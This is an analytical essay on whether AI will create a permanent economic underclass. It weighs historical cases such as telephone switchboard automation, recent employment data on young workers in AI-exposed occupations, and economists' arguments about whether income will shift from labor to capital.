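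AT&T switched to dialing one city at a time. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not until 1939. This let Feigenbaum and Gross compare cities that had switched with cities that had not. They used census records from more than 2,800 cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. They also traced individual operators from one census to the next, using family trees from a genealogy website because many of the women had changed their names when they married.

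After a city automated its telephone exchanges, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. That removed nearly 2 percent of the jobs that young, white, American-born women held there. Operators usually stayed only briefly, so the loss may have closed off a first job to 10 to 15 percent of the women in some age groups.

Women who already worked as operators did badly. Ten years later, they were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than women who had held the same job in cities that had not switched. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those still working were more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. In the 1930s the US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities and found that 51 had new jobs a year later, though many had been unemployed in between and earned less than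 before.

The young women who came after them did much better, and their employment rate did not fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, and others took lower-paid work, such as restaurant jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that young women's wages fell overall, though wage data from the period are limited. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for workers who had become easy to hire. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when employers had less use for these workers.

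AT&T's automation of telephone switchboards is the best evidence here that a local economy can absorb the sudden loss of a major occupation. But AT&T automated only one kind of job, and the technology could not do other work such as typing letters or serving lunch. If AI takes over clerical work, it may affect operators, typists and secretaries at the same time.

### Pay in early industrial Britain

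In Britain, the delay affected workers in general. The economic historian Robert Allen calls it "Engels' pause," after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in the 1840s. Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Wages then grew quickly. Other historians estimate that pay rose earlier, so the length of the pause is uncertain.

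People who competed directly with the machines did worse than average. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) points out that factories drove down the earnings of hand workers in many trades and eventually displaced much of the handicraft sector.

The economist David Ricardo, who watched this happen, first expected machines to benefit everyone, then came to fear that they would leave workers unemployed. Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Ricardo was right about the jobs of his day but would be astonished by employment in 2026, when the share of Americans of prime working age who had jobs was at its highest since 2000. Imas is right about the long run, but on Allen's figures, a weaver who was 30 in 1810 would have been 60 before wages began to catch up.

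### Paying for people

The newer argument for optimism is that people will pay for some things because a person provides them. Thompson wrote his essay in reply to Patel and the economist Philip Trammell, who had argued that once machines can replace all labor, whoever is richest at that point, or their heirs, will end up with nearly everything.

Thompson doubts that people would care much who owned the robots if the robots met everyone's material needs. He also thinks humans will always want other humans. He says listeners want a podcast from a person, mistakes included, and nobody will impress a lover with a flawless gift that any robot could have made. He expects plentiful AI art to make human art more valuable because buyers will care where it came from. He argues that if Trammell and Patel assume people will still be envious in a world of plenty, they should also assume people will still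 want each other's company and work.

That last point is fair, but demand for human work would not necessarily support a large workforce. Thompson's main example is podcasting, where one popular host can serve millions of listeners, so few people would find work as hosts even if listeners strongly preferred humans. He seems to have some doubts himself. In a footnote, he says he is encouraging his daughter to pursue art, and also working hard to build up capital for her.

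Imas, who teaches at the University of Chicago and directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, describes a broader group of jobs, the "relational sector," which provides goods and services that buyers value partly because a human was involved. It includes nurses, teachers, therapists, child care workers and hotel staff as well as artists. A job can belong to it even if machines do most of the tasks. An AI might handle a doctor's insurance forms and make the diagnosis, while patients pay extra for a person to explain it and comfort them.

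Imas points to Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with fewer workers and more machines, then decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas per store. He also notes that the richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and that the gap is larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. By his count, nearly 50 million people in the United States already work in care, education, hospitality and similar fields. He claims only that labor's share of income will not fall to zero, not that it will stay at its present level.

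Jack Clark of Anthropic wants society to deliberately expand work of this kind, such as teaching and nursing. He told Sun that people who would once have gone into customer service could become classroom assistants. Unlike a cash payment, this would let people keep a job and the bargaining power that comes with it.

McGurk and Khachaturov are less hopeful, though they also expect buyers to pay more for work that is verifiably human. They think the extra pay could be high but support few livelihoods. Women, migrants and people on low incomes do much of today's care work, and a higher price for care might not reach them. Some of the demand for human workers also comes from law rather than buyers' preferences. Many professions require a licensed person to take responsibility for a decision, even if AI helped make it, and legislators could change those rules.

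### Whether buyers prefer human work when it costs them something

Surveys suggest that people's preference for human workers weakens as machines improve. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that respondents accepted automating about 30 percent of these occupations today, and 58 percent if AI were better and cheaper than a person. Even then, they did not accept it for the other 42 percent, though objecting in a survey requires no sacrifice.

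Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid real money for art prints, varying how much AI was said to have contributed and how many copies existed. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent and that of an AI-made print by 21 percent. Imas takes this to mean that buyers see anything AI makes as easy to reproduce. So there is a measurable preference for human work, at least for art that people want to own because others can't.

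A preference for human-made work is much harder to find for things people simply use. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by either a human or an AI. Readers rated the story lower when the label said AI, but they were willing to pay about as much to finish it as when the label said human.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market for computer games with 1,025 participants. Some participants designed games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent over three rounds, testing the game as they went. For comparison, an AI gave the same agent a single set of instructions and never tested the result. Buyers said how much they would pay to play each game instead of a plain version, knowing that they might have to pay. In the first of three studies, they offered an average of 47 cents for the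 AI's games and 37 cents for those designed by people. Buyers also offered less for games by professional designers and other creative workers than for the AI's. Both groups of human designers had expected their games to get higher offers than the AI's, and the professionals had expected a lead of 17 cents.

Telling buyers who had designed a game made almost no difference. The AI's games were worth 6.8 cents more when buyers did not know and 6.0 cents more when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Buyers who were not told could not distinguish the two kinds of game.

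This is strong evidence against the idea that human taste will protect creative jobs. It is weaker evidence about nurses and teachers, because buyers played each game for about a minute and never met its designer, and they knew from the label that even the "human" games were made with AI.

In services, customers sometimes prefer a machine to a person. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Human or Robot?*, analyzed 241,517 real choices between human couriers and delivery robots at stations run by the Chinese company Alibaba. Customers were about 11 percent more likely to choose the robot for parcels they wanted to keep private. They leaned slightly toward human couriers in bad weather. A patient with an embarrassing illness might also prefer a machine.

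The most important evidence would show how much more people would pay to keep a human in each kind of job. Imas told Patel that economists have no good data on this and called for a "Manhattan Project for data." Until somebody collects that data, the claim that a relational sector could employ most displaced workers is a plausible guess.

### When machines can learn the new jobs too

In all the historical examples, people could move to work that machines could not yet do. A machine that can learn any task can learn the new tasks too, perhaps before people have finished retraining. *The economics of transformative AI*, a published talk, points out that no economic law requires technology to create jobs; it did so in the past because humans were the bottleneck.

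Kantrowitz (2026) argues in *A Permanent AI-Driven Underclass?* that AI will also make people more capable, because tools powerful enough to enrich their owners will be powerful enough for anyone with an idea to start a company. Some people surely will, but they will still need customers, which cheap tools do not provide. The owners of AI can also use the same tools without these founders, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's market, people directing an AI did worse than an AI working alone.

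Restrepo's supplementary tasks could also keep people employed, though not necessarily with good pay. Compute may always have better uses than some of the work people do, which would leave that work to them.

Imas has the best reply, because it works even if AI can do everything. He accepts that a horse was only a means of pulling the plow, and that the farmer did not care when an engine replaced it. But he argues that when a buyer wants a human, replacing the human makes the product worse, however skilled the machine is. New jobs of this kind would be safe from AI by definition. Imas admits that the argument fails if the preference for humans is too weak or covers too few jobs.

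Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks it probably will cover too few. In a comment on Imas's essay, he notes that the rich have spent more than the poor on things like live performers since the Dark Ages. People today are hundreds of times richer than people then, yet they spend almost none of their income on performers. He thinks this is mainly because inventors kept creating other things to buy. He told Patel that a Mongolian economist in the distant past might have predicted that people would tire of horses, yogurt and yurts and spend everything on singers. Instead they bought cars and phones, and AI could invent new products much faster.

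This is a serious problem for predictions based on what billionaires buy now. Imas replies that singers are too narrow an example, since health care and education are large and growing. His reply works only if people still want humans in those jobs once machines do them well. Trammell himself says it could go either way. Trammell's argument is also about labor's share of income, and workers could still earn good wages from a tiny share of an enormous economy.

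### How fast, and who pays

The optimistic case depends on workers having time to move into new jobs. The share of the American population in agriculture fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points a year between 1810 and 2010, slowly enough that many farmers' children could choose other work. Even telephone operators lost their jobs city by city over two decades. If AI removed half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as Amodei has said it could, people would have to retrain many times faster, and their new jobs would have to stay out of AI's reach long enough to make the retraining worthwhile. The pessimistic case assumes that AI will spread through ordinary businesses about as fast as it improves on tests, although no earlier technology spread that quickly.

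A slower change could cause a different problem. Patel asked his guests about the "messy middle," a scenario described by the researcher Molly Kinder, in which AI is just good enough to replace many workers but adds too little output to compensate them. Trammell thought this possible but unlikely to last, because technology that could replace so many people would probably also make the economy grow fast. Imas worried more that people would move into worse-paid jobs a few at a time, which might never look like an emergency.

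The optimists' argument also depends on customers having money to pay for the new work. Displaced workers can sell services to each other, but whenever they buy something a machine made, their money goes to the machine's owners. It comes back only if the owners buy services from people.

In a hypothetical economy, 90 workers now sell only human services, and 10 owners together receive $9 million a year. The workers spend half their income on each other's services and half on machine-made goods.

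| Owners' income | Share owners spend on human services | Income per worker |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million | 10% | $20,000 |
| $9 million | 2% | $4,000 |
| $90 million | 2% | $40,000 |

In the first row, the owners spend $900,000 on human services. The workers spend another $900,000 on each other's services, so they earn $1.8 million in total. If the owners lose interest in human services, the workers become very poor, even though they still want each other's work as much as before. In the last row, the workers do well because the owners are so rich that 2 percent of their income is a lot of money. So Trammell could be right that people will spend a shrinking fraction of their income on human services, and workers could still earn a good living, provided the owners' income grows faster than that fraction shrinks.

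Wider ownership or public payments would give more people the money to hire one another. Imas's argument also works best for rich countries. He worries more about poor countries, which rely on making standard goods for rich ones and may have too few customers with the money to support a large relational sector.

Governments would have to provide much of the money for the teachers and nurses in Clark's plan, and they now rely heavily on taxing wages. Clark told Sun that AI companies would "have to deliver on the money side." When she asked whether his institute would lobby for the redistribution this implies, he called policy advocacy "the end of a very, very long chain of work."

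## What employment and pay data show so far

If AI were already creating an underclass, employment and pay would be falling in the occupations where AI can do much of the work. People who lost those jobs, or never got one, would also stay out of work for a long time, unable to get hired elsewhere. Falling employment and pay alone would not amount to an underclass, since people shut out of one occupation may find work in another.

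Economists call an occupation "exposed" if AI can do, or help with, many of its tasks. The term applies whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive.

### US totals for November 2026

The United States does not have mass unemployment. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. But the unemployment rate, the share of people working or looking for work who have no job, fell to 4.0 percent. A year earlier it was 4.6 percent, a four-year high according to the Washington Examiner's *Rising unemployment puts threat of AI competition in stark relief* (2026).

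The drop in the unemployment rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The American labor force, about 170 million people, shrank by 1 million over the year. If another million people were counted as unemployed, the rate would be about 4.6 percent, the same as a year before. This count is pessimistic, since some people leave the labor force to retire or move abroad.

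Hourly pay rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, so an hour's pay bought slightly less than before. Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job has one. But if workers were that scarce, employers competing for them should be raising pay at least as fast as prices are rising.

There is very little sign that AI caused November's job losses. Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses lost the most jobs, 31,000, followed by transportation and warehousing with 13,000 and government with 12,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. Spending on AI is also creating jobs. Rainey credits it with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November, and construction firms, whose work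 includes building data centers, added 8,000. Many of those jobs will last only as long as companies keep building.

### The missing white-collar jobs

National totals could hide a problem in office work. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. On that trend there would now be about 33.4 million such jobs, but there are about 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

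The estimate depends heavily on the trend line. The gap of 1.5 million is about 4.5 percent of the expected total and developed over roughly seven years. If white-collar employment had grown about two-thirds of a percentage point more slowly than the trend each year since 2019, for any reason, that would produce the whole gap. An aging population, rather than AI, could account for some of that slowdown.

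White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 missing jobs are growth that the old trend predicted but that didn't happen. The actual fall is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on assuming that the old trend would have continued.

The researchers say these workers are "not being hired in the first place" rather than being laid off. They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while in the broader economy it barely changed.

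Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom during the pandemic are two other possible causes of the fall in white-collar employment. The timing supports them, because the fall started only five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is very early for AI to have changed how many people companies employed. AI has more plausibly prolonged the fall than started it.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

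Some companies say they are cutting jobs because of AI. Sun writes that the payments company Block laid off nearly half its employees in March 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said new coding agents made it possible to restructure any company. Block's share price rose 25 percent in after-hours trading.

That reaction gives other executives a reason to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since investors may prefer a company that is adopting new technology to one that hired too many people. The economist Zoë Hitzig, who used to work at OpenAI, told Sun that when some chief executives say they are cutting jobs because of AI, others feel they have to as well. Some cut jobs before they know whether AI can do the work. Those layoffs result from AI, or at least from beliefs about it, but employers may have to reverse them, as Starbucks did when it rehired baristas.

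Counts of layoffs that companies attribute to AI are poor evidence of how much work AI has taken over. They can be too low because they leave out people whom companies decided not to hire.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on hiring comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), uses ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, then compares employment across the groups for workers of different ages.

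They found no widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, it rose by about 4 percent.

The exception is workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The table applies these figures to 1,000 workers of that age.

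| | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if exposed jobs had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed jobs | 570 | 507 | 627 |
| Less exposed jobs | 430 | 473 | 473 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 | 1,100 |

The study's main result is a 19 percent shortfall in exposed jobs, which have 507 workers instead of the 627 they would have had if employment had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs. The shortfall has kept growing, from 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Every older age group gained jobs overall, and the largest rise, 11 percent, was among those aged 35 to 40.

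Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left jobs fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, which is the opposite of what layoffs would produce. In California, however, Hyman and colleagues found signs of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

The kind of AI use also matters. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use Claude to do tasks for them or to help them do the tasks themselves. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly have AI do the tasks. Where people mostly use AI for help, it didn't fall in the same way, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly faster. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggest that AI is good at knowledge people can write down and teach, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, and worse at what people learn on the job.

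In occupations with few graduates, the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI extends to workers up to age 30. Experience may protect these workers less, and people without degrees have fewer well-paid jobs to fall back on.

Pay has hardly changed in response to AI. Base salaries followed similar paths in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and starting pay for young hires was not clearly related to exposure. Base salary leaves out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in some of the most exposed jobs. Employers may also find it easier to leave a post empty than to offer less for it, so pay could fall later.

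The only sign of an underclass this study finds is falling employment in exposed occupations, and only among the young. Growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. But the records count jobs at particular firms, so they cannot show whether someone who did not become a programmer found different work, went back to college or is still looking.

### How much of the gap comes from AI

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides exposure, such as employing more graduates and having more work that can be done from home. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested rival explanations by comparing occupations similar in each of these respects. The table shows how much employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. The approximate 95 percent ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

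| What the comparison allows for | Relative change | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18% | −25% to −11% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18% | −26% to −10% |
| Remote work | −15% | −24% to −6% |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9% | −19% to +1% |
| All three | −8% | −19% to +3% |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the result, even though they started rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. The occupations hurt most by higher rates tend to be ones like construction, where AI does little. This test relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. Leaving out technology firms, which hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, also changes little.

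Controlling for education makes much more difference, halving the gap. If graduates are struggling because the pandemic damaged their education, or because employers need fewer of them for other reasons, AI is responsible for at most the smaller gap that remains. But if AI is replacing the knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it treats the gaps before and after this adjustment as a range.

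Economists still disagree about how much remote work, rather than AI, explains the weak job market for young workers. McKinsey Quarterly reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work, because beginners are harder to train at a distance. Lambert and Schindler, who used job postings and online professional profiles, found that the connection between AI and junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with ADP's records and still found the connection. The two groups' different data may explain the disagreement.

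A general slowdown in hiring would also hurt young people more than others, since they don't yet have jobs to keep. The effect could be largest in occupations exposed to AI because people tend to enter them later, after college. But the ADP records show a similar gap in jobs that need no degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21.

Cline and Kaymak found that the share of unemployed graduates aged 22 to 27 who find work each month has been falling since about 2000, according to ThePrint. If that share fell from a quarter to a fifth, for example, the average job search would lengthen from four months to five. So longer spells out of work, one sign of an underclass, were already developing two decades before ChatGPT.

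ADP's records also show that employment in exposed occupations was shifting before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in them rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs in the first months of the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise by late 2022. The remaining 17 or so are harder to explain as a return to normal, because they took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level.

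The gap between the most and least exposed young workers is also smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 percent in ADP's records but only 2 percent in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2 percent could be due to chance. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and its sample contains more exposed occupations than the country as a whole. The gap is above 20 percent in both sources for professional, information and financial services. The sources differ on education, health care and public administration, which may be partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its survey.

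Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. There is good evidence that young people are having unusual trouble getting into office jobs exposed to AI. AI probably explains some of this, because the gap is widest where people use AI to replace tasks and has kept growing long after interest rates peaked. But 19 percent is probably too high an estimate of AI's effect, and it should not be applied to the whole country.

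### Danish firms that use AI and firms that do not

The American researchers know which occupations AI could affect, but not which firms use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) provides that information for Denmark. It links a late 2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of each person's pay, hours and occupation. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, journalists and customer support staff.

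They compared changes in pay and hours after ChatGPT's release between people who used chatbots and similar people who did not. If both groups' pay rose by 5 percent, for example, the estimated effect on pay would be zero. The estimates were very close to zero, and precise enough to rule out an average effect on pay or hours larger than 2 percent in either direction. The same was true of daily users and of each of the 11 occupations separately.

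This happened even though Danes were using the technology. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots and provided the tools and training, 93 percent of workers had used them on the job, and 19 percent said they saved more than an hour a day. Of the users, 85 percent spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. Some took on new tasks, such as checking the AI's output. So employers were getting different work from the same people for the same pay.

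Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation, often moving into IT support or office work. Pay grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other workers, though too few people switched to raise the average. This is a little evidence for the optimists' view that AI can help some people move into better jobs. But AI may not have caused all of the increase, because people who are about to move up may also be more eager to try new tools.

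Humlum and Vestergaard found the same fall in early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI that the Stanford economists had found in the United States. But the fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged AI use than at others, and hiring and departures did not differ either. If AI were replacing beginners, we would expect firms using it to hire fewer of them.

AI could still be responsible. A firm that doesn't use AI may lose customers to one that does, or may stop hiring because it expects to need fewer people soon. Firms with and without AI would then both hire fewer beginners, and comparing them would show no difference. The records also end in December 2024, when most people used AI by typing questions into a chatbot. The coding agents that Dorsey cited as his reason for restructuring Block came later.

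Even so, the Danish result seriously weakens the claim that AI caused the whole American gap. That gap was already 13 percent in ADP's records by 2024, and a similar decline in Denmark had no visible link to which firms had adopted AI. AI is more likely to explain the widening since then, which the Danish study does not cover.

### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale University looked more broadly at how the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. If AI were eliminating jobs on a large scale, the share of Americans working in the occupations most at risk should have shrunk. The lab's researchers report in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that the mix was broadly stable. According to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*, the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly moved, and there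 was no growth in the number of unemployed people coming from exposed jobs.

This is good evidence against a general collapse in office work by the summer of 2025. It is compatible with the Stanford results, because a problem that affects only beginners barely changes the national mix of jobs. In the table of 1,000 young workers, 120 jobs are missing. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so the missing jobs come to at most about 1.2 percent of all employment in the sample. A change of that size, spread over three and a half years, could easily go unnoticed in a study of the whole workforce.

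The Yale researchers have since moved partly toward the Stanford view. McKinsey Quarterly reports that they still see no clear effect of AI on the whole economy, but regard the growing gap between younger and older graduates as consistent with an effect on early careers. Anthropic's researchers reached a similar result in March 2026. According to McKinsey's *Rethinking early-career talent in the agentic organization*, they found slower hiring of young people into some jobs exposed to AI, with limited effects on unemployment.

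### Forecasts of employment

Forecasts of what happens next differ widely. Humlum and Vestergaard contrast Amodei's warning of 10 to 20 percent unemployment with a 2025 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, leaving the economy less than 1 percent more productive than it would be without AI. An effect that small could hardly put millions of people out of work. Acemoglu's estimate already looks low, because companies now use agents that, as Sun reports, can work for hours without prompting.

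Amodei's warning was for the period from May 2026 to May 2030. Half a year into that period, unemployment is 4.0 percent. To reach even 10 percent, it would have to rise by 6 percentage points in the remaining three and a half years, putting about 10 million more Americans out of work.

Amodei's forecast that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs is closer to what has happened, but losses so far are still well short of it. The shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations grew by 4 percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026. At that rate, it would reach about 36 percent in May 2030. The shortfall compares exposed jobs with others that are growing, so it is larger than the actual loss of jobs. The number of exposed jobs held by young people has fallen by only 11 percent. The decline would have to speed up a lot for Amodei to be right, and he expects it to as the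 models improve.

The consulting firm McKinsey's estimate falls between these extremes. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million workers in declining occupations, or about 7 percent of American workers, may need to change occupations. The range is 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast employers automate. The report also suggests that the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces.

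The estimates of who would have to change jobs are more worrying than the total. More than 70 percent of the declining employment is in the lower-paid two-fifths of jobs, mainly in office support, retail and transportation. About 60 percent of the growing employment is in the better-paid two-fifths, and roughly 85 percent of growing jobs require a license, certificate or other credential. Only about one in seven of the workers who have to change jobs could do so with little or no retraining. So even with plenty of vacancies, there could be a large group of people whom nobody would hire to fill them.

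The range of 6 to 16 million is a projection based on assumptions about how fast firms adopt the technology, and it does not allow for AI that can do nearly every job. The projected losers also differ from those in ADP's records, who are young people trying to start professional careers. Both groups could lose out, because AI may block entry to good office jobs while eliminating many of the poorly paid ones.

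### Why small effects now do not settle the matter

Experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI have done well so far, which is what optimists would expect, but pessimists might also expect it at this stage. If AI did 90 percent of an accountant's work, cheaper accounts might attract enough customers to keep as many accountants employed on the other 10 percent. Employment figures from that period would look the same whether AI was about to learn the last 10 percent or never would. In Restrepo's model, pay can even jump shortly before AI takes over the last of a worker's tasks.

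Even a large effect on young workers' employment would not prove that a permanent underclass is forming. Automatic telephone exchanges cut young women's employment as operators by far more than any decline in ADP's records, yet the next generation of young women found other jobs. Whether AI is different depends on what happens to people who were 23 in 2024 and could not get a first job in an occupation exposed to AI. If most of them are earning a decent living at 30, the setback was temporary, but nobody can measure that before 2031.

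## Whether income would pass from workers to owners

The second premise is that income passes from workers to the owners of capital. Its best-known defense is Trammell and Patel's December 2025 essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They note that two private firms produce 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, which adds almost nothing to inequality because carrots account for so little of the country's income. Unequal ownership of capital matters much more, because capital has historically earned between 20 and 40 percent of national income in rich countries. Trammell and Patel expect that share to approach 100 percent once machines can do everything.

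### Machines that needed hands

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars, spendthrift heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

They argue that he was wrong about the past because machines needed workers. A workshop with ten carpenters gets a lot of use out of its first ten hammers and very little out of the next ten. As owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less, while carpenters become scarce relative to hammers and their wages rise.

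Owners as a group can even lose income by accumulating more capital. Trammell and Patel compare them to a few people who own all the oases in a desert. Anyone who digs a new one earns more, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls proportionally more than the quantity rises, so their combined income drops while everyone else gets cheap water.

Full automation would remove this correction. In a factory that needs no staff, the thousandth robot would be about as productive as the first, so the return on each robot would stay roughly the same as the number of robots grew.

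Which of these two cases applies depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap capital for labor when their relative price changes. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 5 percent more, it is 0.5. Accumulating capital raises capital's share of income when the elasticity is above 1 and lowers that share when the elasticity is below 1.

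### How replaceable workers have been

Most measurements put the elasticity below 1. Knoblach and colleagues reviewed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, covering 1961 to 2017, and found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States (cited in Trammell and Patel). *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) lists a survey centered on 0.4 to 0.6 and estimates built up from individual factories of 0.5 to 0.7. Even economists who attribute labor's falling share to cheaper machines estimate only about 1.3.

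Indirect evidence supports this. Among countries with equally advanced technology, capital tends to receive a smaller share of income in those with more capital per worker. Inventors also work mostly on saving labor, which would be odd if machines could already do people's work. In an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 robots that do the same work, making the robots 1 percent better is worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better, so inventors would concentrate on the robots. And if capital could keep an economy growing without more labor, each improvement in technology would permanently raise the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

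Piketty's evidence against an elasticity below 1 comes from Britain and France, which both had less capital relative to output in the middle of the 20th century than before or since. With an elasticity below 1, that scarcity should have raised capital's share of income, but the share dipped. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite work by Matthew Rognlie suggesting that the amount of capital and its share did move in opposite directions, once one leaves out housing and accounts properly for wear and changing prices.

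I think they have the better argument about the past. But all of these estimates describe machines that needed people to run them, so they can't show what the elasticity will be for machines that don't. The forecast therefore rests on reasoning about what full automation would mean.

### What the formula gives

Economists usually describe this with a production formula in which the elasticity stays constant. Write k for capital per worker compared with its starting level, a for capital's weight in production, which equals its share of income at the start, and σ for the elasticity. Then:

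capital share = (a × kᵉ) ÷ (a × kᵉ + 1 − a), where e = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Suppose the weight is 0.4 and capital per worker rises tenfold. At an elasticity of 0.5, e is −1, so kᵉ is 0.1, and capital's share is 0.04 ÷ 0.64, or about 6 percent. At an elasticity of 2, e is ½, kᵉ is about 3.16, and capital's share is 1.26 ÷ 1.86, or about 68 percent. The table also shows how incomes change if each worker initially produces $100,000 a year.

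| | Capital share | Output per worker | Pay per worker | Owners' income per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Elasticity 0.5 | 6% | $156,000 | $146,000 | $10,000 |
| Elasticity 1 | 40% | $251,000 | $151,000 | $100,000 |
| Elasticity 2 | 68% | $348,000 | $112,000 | $236,000 |
| Perfect substitutes | 87% | $460,000 | $60,000 | $400,000 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the owners, like the oasis diggers, have ten times the capital but a quarter of their earlier income. At 2, they earn nearly six times as much as before. Pay does not fall in any row, because in this formula more capital raises wages at any ordinary elasticity and leaves them unchanged when machines are perfect substitutes for people. Wages fall only if something else changes, such as machines taking over tasks from people or land running short.

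### Albrecht's reply

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may make it easy to substitute capital for workers, and that capital's share of income could then rise a lot. But he disputes that it would therefore reach 100 percent, since labor's share could fall from 60 percent to 30 and stay there.

He sees only two ways for workers' share of income to reach zero. Machines could be perfect substitutes for people, so that people have no comparative advantage in anything. Or capital could keep growing forever, so that the income from it eventually dwarfs what workers earn.

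Growth can continue forever only if people keep saving, and they save only if the return is high enough. Albrecht supposes that savers want 3 to 5 percent a year for putting off spending. The return must also cover depreciation, the value that machines lose each year, and total depreciation rises as capital accumulates. If the return on one more machine ever drops below its depreciation plus the 3 to 5 percent that savers want, even at some enormous level of wealth, people stop adding machines and the owners' share of income levels off.

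The economy in the table shows how this could happen. Suppose it starts with $300,000 of capital per worker, which earns $40,000, or 13.3 percent. The elasticity is 2, depreciation is 5 percent and savers want 4 percent, so investment must earn 9 percent. The return falls to 9 percent once capital per worker has grown nearly fivefold. Accumulation then stops, with capital's share at about 59 percent. Under these assumptions, the tenfold increase never happens. If investment had to earn less than 5.3 percent, accumulation would never stop, because at this elasticity the return never falls below that.

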